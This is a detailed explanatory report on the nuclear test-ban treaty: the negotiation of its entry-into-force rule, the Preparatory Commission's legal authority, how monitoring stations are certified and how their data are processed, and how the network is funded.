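Several delegations proposed compromises. Russia would accept data of the kind the stations produced, but not intercepted communications or reports from spies. South Africa wanted the treaty organisation to evaluate national information first, and France suggested giving such information less weight than the network's data. The final text allows states to base a request on national information gathered in line with "generally recognised principles of international law". Negotiators understood this phrase to exclude espionage, although the treaty doesn't say so. Ramaker also stated for the record that verification would respect states' sovereignty.

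In return, China got a higher threshold for approving inspections than the United States wanted. China had sought a two-thirds majority of the 51-member Executive Council, or 34 votes, while the United States had sought a simple majority, or 26. In August they agreed on 30, so a state that brought its own evidence would still need the support of more than half the council to get an inspection.

### How 44 states each got a veto

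Early in the talks, several delegations proposed ordinary rules for entry into force. The table compares some of these proposals with the ratifications as of late 2026.

| Condition | Proposed by | Would it be met today? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | Yes |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| 40 states, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Sweden | No |
| 65 states, including all with nuclear reactors or research programmes | Russia | No |
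| All members of the Conference on Disarmament | Britain | No |

The five recognised nuclear powers are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Russia, Britain and China also wanted the treaty to bind India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states with nuclear capabilities outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Egypt and some other Arab states wanted to bind Israel in particular. Naming the three in the treaty would have seemed to recognise them as nuclear powers, so supporters of a strict rule looked for longer lists that included them without singling them out. When British diplomats suggested a formula in March 1996 that plainly covered only these eight states, almost everyone disliked it.

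The United States had suggested a "waiver conference", at which states that had ratified could agree to bring the treaty into force without the rest, provided the five nuclear powers had ratified. Australia and Iran included similar ways around a veto in their own draft treaties. According to Johnson, most delegations expected a list with a similar escape clause.

Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 required ratification by the 37 states due to host either a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory, with no escape clause. The rationale was that hosting a facility already showed some commitment to the treaty. Ramaker later said he had meant the formula as a placeholder to provoke a better proposal. Russia immediately declared it satisfactory and final, and China and Pakistan also endorsed it.

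Scientists had warned against tying the network to this dispute. Mexico pointed out that the formula would give a veto to small states that had not taken part in the negotiations. The formula also used a state's cooperation on monitoring as a reason to put legal pressure on it, so on 26 June India withdrew the four facilities it had agreed to host: a primary seismic station, an auxiliary seismic station, a radionuclide station and an infrasound station.

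India also opposed the treaty because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would not accept limits on its own capability while others kept their weapons. Many diplomats thought India had already decided to stay out. George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asia's nuclear politics, argued in a memo that June that if India was unlikely to join, making its ratification a condition would defeat the purpose and make it politically harder for India to change its mind later.

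British officials expected the opposite. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, later told Johnson that Pakistan had promised to join if the treaty required India's accession. Britain thought India would then be alone outside the treaty and could not hold out for long. Pakistan voted for the treaty in September but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed.

On 20 June, Ramaker had proposed a softer version, under which 75 ratifications would normally be enough if the 37 states had not all ratified within five years. Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan rejected it. At the end of June, after President Bill Clinton raised the matter with the British prime minister, the British government told Weston to be more flexible, but the instruction came too late. On 28 June, Ramaker replaced the list of station hosts with the 44 states now in Annex 2 and declared the negotiations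 over. As a consolation, he included a Canadian idea for a conference on speeding up ratification, and then had to assure India that the conference could not impose sanctions.

The strict rule may not have been necessary for agreement. A former American official told Johnson about a Russian memo proposing that, if the Geneva talks failed, the five nuclear powers make a treaty among themselves that others could join later. That would suggest Russia could have accepted a treaty without the other three. But Johnson could not see the memo, and Berdennikov seemed to doubt that it was authentic.

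Even a rule requiring ratification only by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would have left the treaty out of force today, because China, Russia and the United States are among the nine states whose ratifications are still missing. Only a rule that named no specific states, or a real escape clause, would have avoided this. Johnson argues that a rule naming no states might also have changed how states behaved. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed ratification by any 65 states, and the US Senate approved it just before it took effect, partly because the United States would otherwise have lost influence in the new organisation. The Senate never faced that kind of deadline with the test ban.

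### From Geneva to New York

India blocked consensus on the treaty text in August. The committee then prepared a report on the negotiations that left out the text. India, supported by Iran, stopped the conference from sending the report to the UN General Assembly too.

On 22 August, during a speech of thanks, the Belgian ambassador, Alain Guillaume, asked the conference to issue the draft treaty as an official document at his government's request. Governments often made such requests for agreements negotiated elsewhere. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Western delegations had planned the move in private and had chosen Guillaume partly because he was about to retire and would not suffer from a backlash. Within hours, Australia asked the General Assembly to take up the treaty.

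By the time of the debate, Australia's resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two thirds of the UN's members, so amendments had no chance. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with five abstentions. Several countries that voted for the treaty criticised its entry-into-force rule. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), the main argument for accepting it was that an imperfect treaty would still create a norm that could be used to stigmatise testing. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign the treaty and that it would never enter into force as long as it contained Article XIV.

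### A list of sites fixed in the treaty

The treaty's protocol lists every facility in the network, so the CTBTO Preparatory Commission did not have to negotiate the network again. In an early planning paper, one of its working groups could already work from a budgeted table of seismic stations and recommend that the staff acquire and install the stations through contracts. The list also included the bargains over Nevada and Kazakhstan, so no government could easily reopen them when money became tight.

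The negotiators put the station list in an annex to the protocol so that states could amend it easily as technology and needs changed. But states can't amend it until the treaty enters into force, so the rule in Article XIV froze the formal list as well. The places India gave up appear on it as "to be determined".

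## What authority allows the network to run without a treaty in force?

In September 1996 the treaty had a complete list of stations, but no organisation yet had the power to build them. Article IV requires the verification system to be "capable of meeting the verification requirements of this Treaty" from the day the treaty takes effect. But the organisation that will run it won't exist until that day, so the signatories needed another body, with its own legal basis, to build the system beforehand.

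The signatory states created a preparatory commission in New York on 19 November 1996 by adopting the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). Its stated purpose is "carrying out the necessary preparations for the effective implementation" of the treaty, and every state that signs the treaty is a member. At the time, 137 states had signed and only Fiji had ratified, according to John Carlson (2019), a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Because the commission's authority rests on signatures, its work has never been stopped by the lack of the Annex 2 ratifications the treaty needs to take effect.

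Lawyers disagree about the resolution's legal status. Carlson cites one authority who regards it as a supplementary treaty. Another thinks the signatories did not intend a legal text, but concedes that parts of it make little sense without legal force. Carlson himself relies on what states have done since. They have paid for the commission every year and hosted its stations, which suggests they consider themselves bound.

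The resolution also gives the commission "standing as an international organization" and the power to make agreements. The commission has used that power to settle its legal position in Austria and, in 2000, its relationship with the United Nations (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *History of the Treaty*).

Delegates suspended the commission's first session on 22 November 1996 after failing to agree on a budget, a structure or personnel, as *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) reported. The official reason was "lack of time", according to CTBTO's report of the session. The delegates met again in March 1997, and the staff started work in Vienna on the 17th of that month.

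### From testing to continuous monitoring

The network runs today under paragraph 14 of the resolution, which has the commission supervise the "technical testing and, pending their formal commissioning, provisional operation as necessary" of the data centre and the stations. Another paragraph lets the commission spend members' money on running and maintaining them. The commission also had to take over the scientists' GSETT-3 trial, which was already running, and arrange an uninterrupted transition to the new network.

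The resolution sets no time limit on provisional operation and does not define how much of it is "necessary". The network cannot be formally commissioned until the treaty's parties hold their first conference, where they will adopt the operating manuals and formally establish the network. The commission exists until that conference ends, and the resolution sets no other end date for it if the treaty never enters into force.

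Some members have asked whether preparation includes routinely sending data to Vienna and on to governments. Carlson considers it "unduly narrow" to exclude this. He argues that the data centre and national analysts can be ready only if they have practised on many kinds of real events, recorded by as many stations as possible. This is a good argument, since occasional tests can't show whether a system works around the clock. But it sets no limit on how long preparation can last, because staff and equipment change and there is always something left to test.

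In 2016 the UN Security Council encouraged host states to send their data on a testing and provisional basis. It kept this legal wording even though it recognised that the monitoring was already contributing to regional stability.

Formal preparations also continue. The data centre's commissioning plan has seven phases. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), experts were still drafting the acceptance plan for the sixth phase in 2025, when the communications network carried an average of 36 gigabytes of data and products a day.

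The treaty is also unclear about how complete the system must be. *Article IV*, a US government analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the treaty does not quantify its verification requirements. The United States believes that not every station has to be working when the treaty enters into force. The commission will have to report on the system's readiness to the first conference of the parties.

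### Who makes the decisions

All the signatories sit in the commission's plenary, which sets policy. Working Group A prepares decisions on administration and the budget, and Working Group B prepares those on verification. In 2025 Working Group B's two sessions ran for ten and eleven days, while Working Group A's ran for two and three. Working Group B's experts also reviewed six presentations that year on NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that works out which signals from different stations belong to the same event, before the group approved the program's results as the starting point for the human analysts.

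The Provisional Technical Secretariat carries out the decisions. Its staff can come only from signatory states.

Under the 1996 resolution, members should decide everything by consensus. If they cannot, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to find a compromise. After that, a simple majority of those present and voting can decide procedural questions, and two thirds can decide substantive ones. Members more than a year behind on a payment normally lose their vote.

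A single government therefore cannot formally block the commission the way India blocked the treaty text at the Conference on Disarmament. But a government that loses a vote still controls the stations on its territory, because host states own and operate them under Article IV.

### Agreements with host states

The commission needs the host country's cooperation to inspect a site, bring in equipment or repair a station. A facility agreement sets the rules for this work. It also gives the commission privileges and immunities, including exemption from taxes and customs duties. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed such an agreement or a similar arrangement, and 42 of these were in force. The commission and Indonesia concluded the newest one that year.

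Customs rules matter because the commission delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025. If a replacement part is held up at the border, the station may stay offline until the part arrives. CTBTO's 2025 background document says the agreements have made repairs faster and cheaper.

A station can nevertheless work without an agreement. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified all but 30 of the 337 facilities, confirming that they met their technical specifications. At least nine of the 39 host states without an agreement must therefore have had a certified facility, even if each of the 30 uncertified ones was the only facility in its country.

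### Who may see the data

The treaty would give its parties "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to all stored data. The commission already gives this access to every signatory, so the United States and China, which have not ratified, receive the same data as states that have. According to a paper from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), signatories can obtain the data centre's products at any hour "without any condition". Governments name authorised users, who connect through secure accounts. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed and have no right to this access.

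Since 2022 the commission has run a programme to help signatories that lack the analysts or equipment to use the data, and 17 have set up or revived a national data centre.

Outsiders have much less access to the data. Researchers can apply for a free contract that covers specific data, and at the end of 2025 there were 28 active contracts with 60 users in 13 countries. Twenty-two states also have agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings. The treaty requires confidentiality for information about civil and military activities learned during verification, but it does not restrict the exchange of data for science.

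These generous terms also remove a possible reason to ratify. Carlson reports the argument that the United States cannot expect to keep receiving the data indefinitely while refusing to ratify the treaty. The JIIA paper warns that governments may lose interest in bringing the treaty into force if provisional operation goes on too long.

### What has to wait

| Task | Before entry into force | After entry into force |
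|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The commission trains inspectors, buys equipment and holds exercises | A party can request an inspection, and the Executive Council votes on it |
| Clarifying a suspicious event | Governments can ask questions, but the treaty's procedure does not apply | The state concerned has 48 hours to answer |
| Taking up a suspected violation | Governments can act alone, together or through the UN | The treaty's own bodies can consider the case and take measures |
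| Settling a legal dispute about the treaty | Governments use ordinary diplomacy | The treaty's bodies can seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice, if the UN General Assembly authorises it |

According to the American analysis, governments will still judge compliance after the treaty enters into force, because the permanent organisation's staff will have no power to state conclusions about it. Today, no political body has the power to consider the evidence and order an inspection.

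Until the treaty enters into force, the commission can only pass on its data and analysis, and governments decide how to respond. The Security Council called North Korea's tests a threat to international peace and demanded that the country stop. The Council's authority to do this comes from the UN Charter, so it could act even though North Korea had never signed the test ban. It would be much harder for the Council to act against one of its five permanent members, which can veto its resolutions.

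Governments could do more on their own. Article IV asks parties to "make every effort to clarify and resolve" a concern, where possible, before they request an inspection. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2024) suggests that nuclear-armed signatories start doing this informally now, for instance by declaring what they do at their test sites and inviting visitors. That may be easier before an accusation than after one. The group's case studies of the chemical and biological weapons conventions indicate that formal consultations give states a public stage that they can misuse. The test-ban signatories have not agreed how much effort counts as "every effort".

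### Proposals to apply the treaty early

Several writers have proposed provisional application, which would legally bind consenting states to some or all of the treaty's rules before it enters into force. This differs from provisional operation, which means running the equipment to prepare it. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows provisional application if the treaty provides for it or if "the negotiating States have in some other manner so agreed". The test ban treaty has no such provision, so states would need a separate agreement. One precedent is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which governments applied provisionally for 47 years.

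A paper from the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018) describes an arrangement in which the states that have ratified the treaty would agree collectively to apply it until the remaining ratifications arrive. Supporters expect this to raise the political cost of testing and put pressure on the holdouts. *Towards non-proliferation*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, makes this argument.

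Carlson doubts that states could apply the whole treaty this way. He takes "negotiating States" to mean every state that took part in adopting the treaty at the UN General Assembly, so he thinks the Assembly would have to pass another resolution. Some governments might need new domestic approval. All the ratifying states would also have to agree, or the treaty could split into two systems with different members.

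Even if they did agree, the inspections would leave out most of the states that have nuclear weapons. Of those nine states, only Britain and France now have a ratification in place. Nearly all the other ratifying states have already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Carlson sees more promise in provisionally applying only Article I, the ban itself. States could do this voluntarily, without a new council or budget. He worries most that low participation would look like weak support for the treaty. Some states have already objected to provisional application, and he warns against dividing the commission's members over it.

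Carlson also discusses a waiver, in which the ratifying states would declare the treaty in force among themselves without the missing Annex 2 states. The negotiators rejected a waiver clause in 1996, and the treaty's conferences on ratification have no express power to grant a waiver. Carlson nevertheless thinks it could work if every ratifying state agreed and then behaved as if the treaty were in force. But he asks whether a waiver would push the holdouts to ratify or reduce the pressure on them. A waiver also would not end provisional operation, because stations in signatory states that had not ratified would still need temporary arrangements.

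### What Russia's withdrawal changed

Membership of the commission depends only on signing the treaty. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remained a signatory, so it kept its seat, its right to the data and its duty to contribute to the budget. The commission still helps to maintain the Russian stations. In 2025 it trained Russian station operators in Dubna and had renovation projects under way at Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino.

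Russia lost its formal say at the conferences on speeding up ratification, where only ratifying states can make decisions. States that have only signed attend as observers, although Carlson notes that in practice they take part alongside the ratifying states.

The effect on Russia's legal duty not to test is less clear. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" before it enters into force, unless the delay becomes undue. A state that has only signed has the same duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. In 2016 Russia and the other four recognised nuclear powers declared that a nuclear explosion would defeat the test ban's object and purpose. Other governments therefore still have a legal argument against a Russian test, based on Russia's signature, but Russia could now weaken that argument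 by announcing that it will not ratify again.

The withdrawal also damaged the proposal to apply Article I early. Carlson had thought it important to include the three nuclear-armed states that had ratified by 2019, one of which was Russia.

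## How is a station built, certified and connected to the data centre?

Work on the network began with site surveys. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission funded them in its first budget, for 1997, along with seismic stations, computers for the data centre and a communications line from Arlington to Vienna. At a new site, surveyors measure background noise and check the rock, power supply, access and land ownership.

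Many of the first stations needed much less, because equipment was already there. Mykkeltveit and Fyen (1997), who were planning the work on Norway's six stations, wrote that the country's large seismic array already met nearly all the specifications and lacked only a way to authenticate its data. Mina, Nevada, also had an older station, which had monitored the American test site. CTBTO counts the array that replaced it among the network's first certified stations.

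### What a station has to achieve

Working Group B, the commission's technical committee, sets minimum requirements for each technology. The main ones for a primary seismic station and a radionuclide station are:

| Requirement | Primary seismic station | Radionuclide station (particles) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Instrument noise at least 10 decibels below the quietest natural background at the site | Detection of 10 to 30 microbecquerels of barium-140 per cubic metre of air |
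| Measurement | Clock accurate to 10 milliseconds, or 1 millisecond between sensors in an array | At least 500 cubic metres of air through the filter every hour |
| Timeliness | Data in Vienna within 5 minutes | Result within 72 hours of the start of sampling |
| Availability | 98 per cent of the expected data | 95 per cent |
| Authentication | Digital signature | Digital signature |

Ten decibels below the background means the instrument's noise has less than a third of the amplitude of the ground noise. Ten microbecquerels is slightly less than one radioactive decay a day in each cubic metre of air, so the radionuclide station has to filter a large volume of air.

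According to the CTBTO, radionuclide particle stations averaged 95.5 per cent availability in 2024, while primary seismic stations averaged 87.8 per cent, well below their requirement.

### Testing and certification

The commission considers a station installed when its equipment is in place and testing can begin. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, prepared the Mina station for certification. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, describe the procedure they used, in which some of the steps could overlap:

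1. The station operator collects documents, including maps, land leases, circuit diagrams, noise measurements, repair procedures and a list of spare parts.
2. Engineers test the components. They place the seismometer next to one of known sensitivity and compare the recordings. They also feed known voltages into the digitiser, which converts the sensor's voltage into numbers, and check its clock against GPS.
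3. The station runs on trial, for at least three months in some cases, while engineers look for gaps, spikes and breakdowns.
4. Sandia holds a rehearsal visit. Its engineers test how the station recovers from a power failure, a restart and the loss of its GPS signal, and whether it stores data during a communications failure and sends them later.
5. A team from Vienna visits, chooses its own tests and lists any problems that the operator must fix.
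6. Once the team is satisfied, a separate group in the secretariat reviews its recommendation and approves the certification.

Authentication caused the most trouble. The station has to use a secret key to calculate a digital signature from its data, and recipients check the signature with the matching public key. Herrington and colleagues partly blame the secretariat for not giving operators and manufacturers detailed specifications.

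Someone could interfere with a sensor so that it doesn't record real ground motion, and its data would still carry a valid signature. Stations therefore also have tamper detectors and physical security. *Putting the CTBT into practice* adds that many stations overlap in coverage, so if a state falsified one station's data to hide an explosion, other stations might still detect it.

### The contract to run it

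Once a station is certified, the commission usually contracts its operator to run and maintain it. In 2025 it had such contracts for 170 certified stations and noble gas systems, and 141 stations followed a standard operation and maintenance plan. The host state, however, pays the running costs of auxiliary seismic stations.

Larger jobs go out to tender. In CTBTO's *Design, Upgrade of Infrastructure and Support Services for IMS Primary Seismic Station* (2024), the commission invited bids for work at Norilsk in Russia. Only Russian companies could apply, and the winner would need the station operator's permission to enter the site. The commission wanted a fixed price, free of customs duties and value added tax under its facility agreement with Russia and a later Russian order. All goods and services had to come from states that had signed the treaty. The commission could judge the bids and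 pay for the work, but it depended on the host state for the contractor and access.

### Why construction slowed

The verification system was originally expected to take three years to prepare, according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. Certification alone has already taken more than 25 years.

| Date | Certified facilities |
|---|---|
| Around 2000 | The first primary seismic stations, including Mina, Yellowknife in Canada and Hamar in Norway |
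| November 2001 | Two more, a seismic array in northern Norway and a laboratory in Austria |
| Early 2000s | 46, after 12 certifications in a single month |
| March 2019 | 297 |
| End of 2025 | 307 (293 stations and 14 laboratories) |

The March 2019 figure, from CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Global Overview* (2019), implies an average of about 16 certifications a year since 2000. In the nearly seven years that followed, the total rose by only ten, about one and a half a year. The total passed 300 between March 2019 and mid-2023, when the network had 291 certified stations plus its laboratories.

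One reason is that the early work included many upgrades. For example, Norway and the United States built the array in northern Norway in 1987 for research on test-ban monitoring, according to CTBTO's *Monitoring stations in Norway and Austria certified*. By the end of 2025, only 28 stations still needed certification. Eight had their equipment, two were under construction, and the commission was negotiating first contracts for five. Work on the other 13 had not started.

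Seven of the eight installed stations were auxiliary seismic stations, whose running costs can be hard for developing countries to meet. The main obstacle for stations that have barely been started seems to be political. The CTBTO credits "political agreements" and outreach for recent progress in countries where there had been little or none. More money or better engineering would not be enough where the government hasn't agreed to the work.

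### From a tremor to a list of events

The station at Mina records ground motion, adds the time and signs the data. The data then travel to Vienna over the Global Communications Infrastructure, a network of satellite, mobile, internet and land links that is closed to outsiders and covers more than 100 countries and territories. Some stations send their data through a national centre first, as Mina did during its certification tests. The signature protects the data even if someone gets into the network.

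The commission requires the network's contractor to keep it available 99.5 per cent of the time. The CTBTO reports that availability in 2025 fell short, at 96.6 per cent, largely because of long power cuts and maintenance at some stations. Excluding those sites, it was 99.6 per cent. The higher figure is a fairer measure of the contractor's performance, but the lower one is closer to what users of the data experienced.

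In Vienna, software compares the average strength of each seismic signal over a short period with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the short-term average jumps relative to the longer one. For signals from an array, it also calculates the wave's direction and speed. For infrasound, it looks for the same pressure pattern crossing several sensors.

Each detection gives the arrival of a wave at one station. The next step is to decide which detections came from the same event. This is difficult because waves from different events overlap, and many detections come from local noise. The data centre produces three automatic lists:

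- After one hour, the first list uses the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. The software then requests recordings from auxiliary seismic stations that may help.
- After four hours, the second list adds those recordings and infrasound, which travels more slowly.
- After six hours, the third list includes data that arrived late.

Since 2001 the centre has made these lists with a program called Global Association, which divides the Earth's surface into a grid and tests which detections an event in each cell could explain. This produces many overlapping candidate events, and the program chooses between them using rules that are difficult to tune.

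### How arrival times fix a location

A simplified example shows how the location works. Suppose the Earth is flat, the explosion is at the surface, and P-waves travel at a constant 8 kilometres a second. Three stations record the first wave:

| Station | Position | Arrival time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Starting point of the map | 12:01:15 |
| B | 1,000 km east of A | 12:01:40 |
| C | 360 km east and 1,480 km north of A | 12:02:05 |

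The three unknowns are how far east the explosion was, how far north it was, and when it happened. With a trial time of 12:00:00, the wave took 75 seconds to reach A, 100 to reach B and 125 to reach C, so the distances are 600, 800 and 1,000 kilometres. A circle of radius 600 kilometres around A and one of 800 kilometres around B cross at two points, 360 kilometres east of A and 480 kilometres north or south of it. Only the northern point is 1,000 kilometres from C, so the explosion was there.

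The three circles meet at one point only if the assumed time of the explosion is correct. If we assumed it happened ten seconds earlier, every distance would be 80 kilometres longer, and the northern crossing point of the circles around A and B would be about 894 kilometres from C instead of the required 1,080.

If C's arrival is read one second late, the calculated location moves by about 4.7 kilometres. Nothing reveals the mistake, because three arrival times can still fit three unknowns exactly. A fourth station, D, is 360 kilometres west and 1,440 kilometres north of A, and its correct arrival time is 12:02:30. With D included, no location fits all four times exactly. The best fit is only about 3.4 kilometres from the true location, and mismatches of up to 0.4 seconds show that there is an error.

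More stations help in the same way, especially if they surround the event. With four stations in each of the three original directions, random reading errors would cause half as much uncertainty in the location. Extra stations help less with an error they all share, such as a wrong assumption about the speed of the waves.

On the real Earth, P-waves speed up and bend as they go deeper, so the data centre uses tables of travel times and corrections for individual stations. Depth is a fourth unknown, and it matters because an explosion that the centre wrongly places hundreds of kilometres down would look like an earthquake.

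### What the analysts add

Analysts review the third and final automatic list, correcting arrival times, deleting false events and adding events the software missed. Sometimes the software has split one earthquake into two events or combined signals from two earthquakes into one. Between January 2018 and April 2021, the final automatic list averaged about 163 events a day, and the analysts' full list about 134.

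Not all of those go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, the main product that states receive. An event qualifies only if at least three primary stations detect it and there are enough consistent measurements. Small events far outnumber large ones, so lowering the threshold would quickly give the analysts more work than they could handle.

Once the data centre has screened the events, National Data Centres can download the results from a secure website or receive them over the communications network that serves the stations. The data centre also gives them software called "NDC in a box", so they can check its results and combine them with recordings from their own stations.

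### NET-VISA

In 2009 the data centre and outside computer scientists began work on NET-VISA, which Working Group B approved in 2025 as the analysts' new starting point. Like Global Association, it works with detections made by other software. It uses past analyst-reviewed bulletins to estimate how likely each station is to detect an event and how often the station produces false detections. It then looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections, by moving events, reassigning signals and removing events that explain too little.

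Analysts have used the program since January 2018 as a second check, after reviewing the list from Global Association. The centre compared both programs with the Reviewed Event Bulletin for July 2018 to July 2019:

| Measure | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin events that the program found | 69.8 per cent | 86.4 per cent |
| Program's events that were not in the bulletin | 55.9 per cent | 52.5 per cent |

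NET-VISA therefore missed about 14 per cent of the bulletin's events instead of 30 per cent. That is a reduction of just over half, close to the roughly 60 per cent its developers, Arora, Russell and Sudderth, had reported earlier. More than half of the events NET-VISA reported did not make the bulletin. Some were false and others were real but too small to qualify, so analysts still have a lot of work to do.

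The comparison is not fully independent, because analysts built the bulletin partly from the two programs' output. In a separate test on events from 2013 that outside seismologists had located to within five kilometres, NET-VISA found more than either Global Association or the analysts had. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, which also used a Chinese earthquake catalogue, found NET-VISA generally better, though it missed some events that Global Association had detected. NET-VISA also seems slightly worse with earthquakes deeper than 300 kilometres.

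A more serious worry is that a program trained mostly on earthquakes might reject an explosion in a place where earthquakes are rare. NET-VISA rates events in such places as less likely, but never as impossible. For North Korea's 2013 test, the location took 12.7 points off a total score of more than 800, so the evidence from the stations easily outweighed it. A very small explosion that few stations detected would have less evidence in its favour, and one large test cannot show how the program would score it.

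Experts also worried that the program's weekly retraining could go wrong and disrupt daily work. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version trained on up to about ten years of data and then left unchanged for a year or more. In the paper's test of about eight weeks, this version raised the share of matching events from 77 to 78 per cent. The gain is small, but the main purpose was stability, and Working Group B approved this version.

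### Tracing xenon back to its source

A xenon detection shows when and where the gas was sampled, but not which direction it came from. To identify possible sources, analysts use atmospheric transport modelling, which calculates how winds carry and dilute the gas. They can run the calculation backwards, releasing virtual particles at the station for the sampling hours and using weather data to trace where that air had been over the previous days.

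The result is a series of maps, one for each earlier period, showing how much a release at each place would have contributed to the sample. If one becquerel released at a suspected site would add 10⁻¹⁶ becquerels per cubic metre at the station, a measurement of 10⁻³ becquerels per cubic metre would imply a release of 10⁻³ divided by 10⁻¹⁶, or 10¹³ becquerels. Analysts can judge whether an explosion of the size estimated from the seismic data could have leaked that much. They also have to allow for decay, since half of any xenon-133 disappears in about five days.

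One sample usually leaves a large area where the gas could have come from. A second detection can narrow that area, and so can a station that detected nothing even though the wind would have carried the gas there. If seismic stations have located a suspicious event, analysts can check whether air from that place and time could have reached the xenon detector. A match makes the connection plausible but doesn't prove it, because the same winds may have carried xenon from a reactor or a medical isotope plant. Errors in the weather data also grow as analysts trace the air further back in time.

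The commission runs three movable xenon systems in Japan to understand the normal background better. They are at Horonobe, Mutsu and, since January 2025, Fukuoka. National centres can use the commission's WEB-GRAPE software to study possible sources themselves.

### What remains to be done at the data centre

The data centre's commissioning plan has seven phases. The first four cover design and planning, and the last three are meant to make the centre fully available. In 2025 staff finished the reports on a 2024 experiment, and experts met twice to complete the sixth revision of the acceptance plan for phase six.

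Since December 2018 the centre has also been rebuilding the system that processes seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data, partly with software donated by the United States. Analysts from 25 national centres tested its new interface, and staff have begun checking a new program for locating events. The centre is still developing software for expert technical analysis, a service under the treaty's protocol that would examine particular events in more detail. One method compares a new event's waveforms with those of earlier events.

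The communications network is also due for replacement, and CTBTO planned to ask for proposals for the fourth-generation network in 2026. The experts are therefore writing acceptance tests for a data centre whose software and communications links are both about to change.

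## Who has paid for the network, and how much has it cost?

In its first budget decision, CTBTO set aside about $27.5 million for 1997. Its budget for 2025 was $139.3 million. Over those 29 years, its budgets totaled $3,145.76 million, or about $108 million a year. CTBTO says around 80 per cent goes to verification, which would be roughly $2.5 billion. The rest pays for work such as administration, legal services and promoting the treaty.

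During the negotiations, SIPRI reported that the treaty's organisation might cost $60–80 million a year to run. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so the 2025 budget roughly matches that forecast after adjusting for inflation. But the forecast was for a finished network, and the commission is still paying to build some of it.

### Two currencies and two exchange rates

The commission sets its budget partly in dollars and partly in euros to limit the effect of exchange-rate changes. The 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. To get a single figure, the commission counts each euro as one dollar, which gives $139.3 million. In July 2025 a euro was worth about $1.17, which would make the total about $149 million.

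The official total for 1997 to 2025 adds $1,772.95 million to €1,175.13 million, converted to dollars at the July 2025 exchange rate. Counting each euro as one dollar would give $2,948 million, almost $200 million less. Adding up the yearly headline figures therefore doesn't give the official total.

In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Mary Beth Nikitin (2016) of the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reported the 2016 budget as $37.2 million plus €80.7 million. She gave the total as $117.9 million at an exchange rate of $1.11 to the euro, but that figure adds the two amounts without converting the euros to dollars. At her stated rate, the total would be about $126.8 million.

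### How the bill is divided

Most of the money comes from assessed contributions, which are shares of the budget that the commission asks every signatory to pay. Under the 1996 resolution, the commission's costs "shall be met annually by all States Signatories", whether or not they have ratified. According to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, the shares are based on a scale that the UN General Assembly adopts every three years for its own budget, under which richer countries pay more. The commission adjusts this scale for its different membership and approves the result each year.

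The adjustment is needed because the signatories have to cover the shares of UN members that have not signed the treaty, such as India and Pakistan. The effect on each payer is small. The United States, for example, pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and its share of the commission's budget in 2016 was 22.39 per cent.

Part of the budget goes into a separate Capital Investment Fund for installing and upgrading stations. The fund received $557.57 million from 1997 to 2025, about 18 per cent of the total, or an average of $19 million a year. Building and upgrading stations has therefore cost much less than the other verification work, which includes running the stations, analysing the data and preparing for inspections.

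Some of the commission's funds run over several years, so its spending in a given year can differ from the budget. In 2025 it spent $158.0 million, including $23.5 million from the Capital Investment Fund and $11.9 million from multi-year funds.

Governments also voluntarily contribute money, equipment or staff. The CTBTO lists 13 states that did so in 2025, including the United States, Kazakhstan and Portugal. Some donors pay to run certified stations or lend experts free of charge. The European Union gave a large grant that supports auxiliary seismic stations, among other things.

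Those stations need outside help because the commission does not normally pay to run them. The host state pays for operation, maintenance and replacement parts unless a donor does. The commission pays only to authenticate the data and send them to Vienna, which usually means paying for a computer at the station and a backup power supply. Its budget covers much more for primary seismic stations and for stations that use the other three technologies.

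Because of this rule, the commission's accounts leave out much of what host states spend, so the whole network has cost more than $3.1 billion.

### A frozen budget

In late 2025 the commission froze its budget for 2026 and 2027, keeping the 2026 budget at the 2025 level of $139,308,800. This amounts to a cut because prices keep rising. If they rise by 3 per cent a year, the same sum will buy about 6 per cent less after two years.

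Agreement on the budget took extensive consultations by the Philippine ambassador, Evangelina Bernas, who chaired the working group on administration and the budget, according to *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership in Passing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*.

A surplus of $26.1 million from 2022 and 2023 made the freeze easier to accept. The commission's members gave up their claim to $12.4 million of it, and $9.9 million of that went towards maintaining the stations. The commission can't count on a similar surplus every time.

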